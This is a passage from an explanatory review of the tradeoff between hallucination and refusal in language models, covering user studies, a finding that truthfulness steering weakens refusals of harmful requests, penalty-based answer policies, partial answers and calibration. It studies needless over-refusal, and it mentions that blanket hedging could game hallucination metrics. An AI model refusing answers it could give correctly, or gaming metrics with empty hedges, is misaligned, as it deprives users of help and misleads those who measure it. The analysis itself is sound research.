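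The ratings probably overstate how much people would prefer hallucinations in serious use. The participants weren't asking the questions for their own purposes, and wrong answers didn't harm them. When asked directly, they agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, with an average rating of 4.1 out of 5. The study also covered only two refusal rates, 11% and 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon gives no full answer to 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions, though those are much harder than most questions users ask.

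### What truthfulness can cost in safety

Suppressing hallucination can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two existing methods that make answers more truthful by changing a model's activations. Both made Llama 3 8B more accurate on TruthfulQA, but the model then complied with more harmful requests. The same happened when the researchers steered the model against a hallucination direction they had trained themselves. Gentle steering made the model only slightly more truthful and slightly less safe, and stronger steering increased both effects.

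Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that the two behaviours share components. Some of the attention heads that contribute most to false answers also contribute to refusals, so changing those heads to prevent false answers weakens refusals as well. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals if it updates the shared heads. They suspect that, because of this overlap, heavy safety training suppresses some of a model's factual knowledge.

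To fix this, they use sparse autoencoders to find separate directions for refusal and hallucination within the shared heads, then restrict fine-tuning so that it leaves the refusal directions intact. They report that a model trained this way kept its refusals and its performance on commonsense reasoning, without hallucinating more. This makes fine-tuning safer, but keeping hallucination from increasing is a weaker result than reducing it.

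The methods they examined push a model towards true answers rather than towards "I don't know". Abstention could affect safety differently, since different kinds of refusal share many features. Reducing hallucinations does not necessarily make a model less safe, since adding a hallucination vector during training made models refuse more harmful requests in experiments by Tang and colleagues.

### The price of honesty or an avoidable error

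On one view, an honest model with incomplete knowledge has to withhold some answers that would have been right, and the developer must decide how many in each category, based on the stakes. The next table applies three penalties for wrong answers to the invented example from the start of this section, with 1 point for each right answer and 0 for declining.

| Groups the model answers | Wrong answer costs 0.2 | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 9 |
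|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 61.6 | 36 | −220 |
| The 95% and 70% groups | 56.8 | 48 | −40 |
| The 95% group only | 37.6 | 36 | 20 |

The best policy depends on the penalty. A quiz app might reasonably answer everything, but a service that gives drug doses should answer only the 95% group, even though that means losing 30 right answers. Nahar and colleagues similarly argue that clinical or legal systems shouldn't relax their standards just because users dislike refusals.

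The opposing view is that much of the loss is avoidable error, and that calling it a necessary tradeoff excuses poor training. A judge's errors led Llama to withhold capitals of former states that it could have given correctly, and Jain and colleagues prevented many needless refusals by adding contrast examples. Neither case, nor the improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, involved a fixed tradeoff between honesty and helpfulness.

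The two views can both be right about different questions. Losing a right answer is avoidable if another available method would have kept it without giving more wrong answers, and otherwise unavoidable. To find out which, researchers can make a model answer the questions it declined, as Yue and Vance did, and compare its success rate with the threshold set by the penalty for a wrong answer. Their rewards put that threshold at 50%, and Llama could name nearly all the former-state capitals it had declined to name, so those refusals were errors. If it had got only 30% right, refusing would have been reasonable under those rewards.

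This test needs separate results for each category, because the model can stop answering one category without any change in overall scores. It also needs the original model's answers to the same questions, in case training has damaged what the model knows. Even if few of the answers to declined questions would be right, a better signal might still pick them out. Researchers could check this by plotting right answers against wrong answers for several signals, such as a probe on the activations and agreement among repeated answers, and comparing them at equal answer rates. If the best signal still can't separate right from wrong answers in a category, the remaining loss can't be avoided for now. Misconceptions about famous people seem to be such a category in small models.

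A developer can't use either measurement to decide what penalty to choose. To find out, researchers would have to give people real tasks in one category and vary the threshold for refusing, so that the model refuses the questions it is likely to get wrong. They would then count correct decisions and harmful mistakes, and measure the time people spent looking elsewhere for answers. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute because people rate hallucinations higher than refusals.

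Current evidence strongly suggests that small models fine-tuned to abstain make avoidable errors. It is harder to tell whether the best commercial models do, because Artificial Analysis publishes how many questions Gemini 4 Carbon leaves without a full answer, but not how many of those it would have answered correctly.

### Partial answers and stated uncertainty

A model that is unsure of the full answer can give a partial one instead of declining. Suppose a user asks for the year of an obscure battle, and the model has a 40% chance of naming the right year but a 90% chance of naming the right decade. If a right year is worth 1 point to the user, a right decade is worth half a point, and a wrong answer of either kind is worth −1, then naming the year is worth −0.2 on average, declining is worth 0, and naming the decade is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. In a longer reply, such as a biography,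 the model can likewise give the facts it can state reliably and list the ones it lacks.

Benchmarks give developers little reason to train models to give partial answers. AA-Omniscience counts a partial answer as neither correct nor incorrect, so a model that names the right decade may score no higher than one that declines to answer.

If a model states its uncertainty, it can still give the full answer and let the user decide how much confidence is enough. In the invented example, the model could answer the 70% group and add that it is about 70% sure. Someone settling a bet could use all 30 answers, while a pharmacist could check each one. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, which the Brier score can test. The score is the average of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For the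 70% group, claiming certainty scores 0.30, claiming 50% scores 0.25, and claiming 70% scores 0.21.

Without such a test, hedging can make a model look better than it is. A false answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" no longer counts as a confident one, so a developer could reduce measured hallucination by attaching the phrase to every reply. The phrase would then carry no information. Hedges are useful only if the model attaches them to wrong answers much more often than to right ones.

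Users may not welcome hedges either. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which first-person expressions of doubt made people rely less on a model's answers, which helps when an answer is wrong but also leads people to discount correct ones. In their own study, people were generally more satisfied with replies that they thought the AI was confident about (the average correlation was 0.56), but this doesn't show that confidence caused the satisfaction, and none of the replies were hedged. The refusals all used the same fixed sentence, with or without a reason. The researchers suggest testing alternatives such as partial answers, requests for clarification and pointing the user elsewhere.
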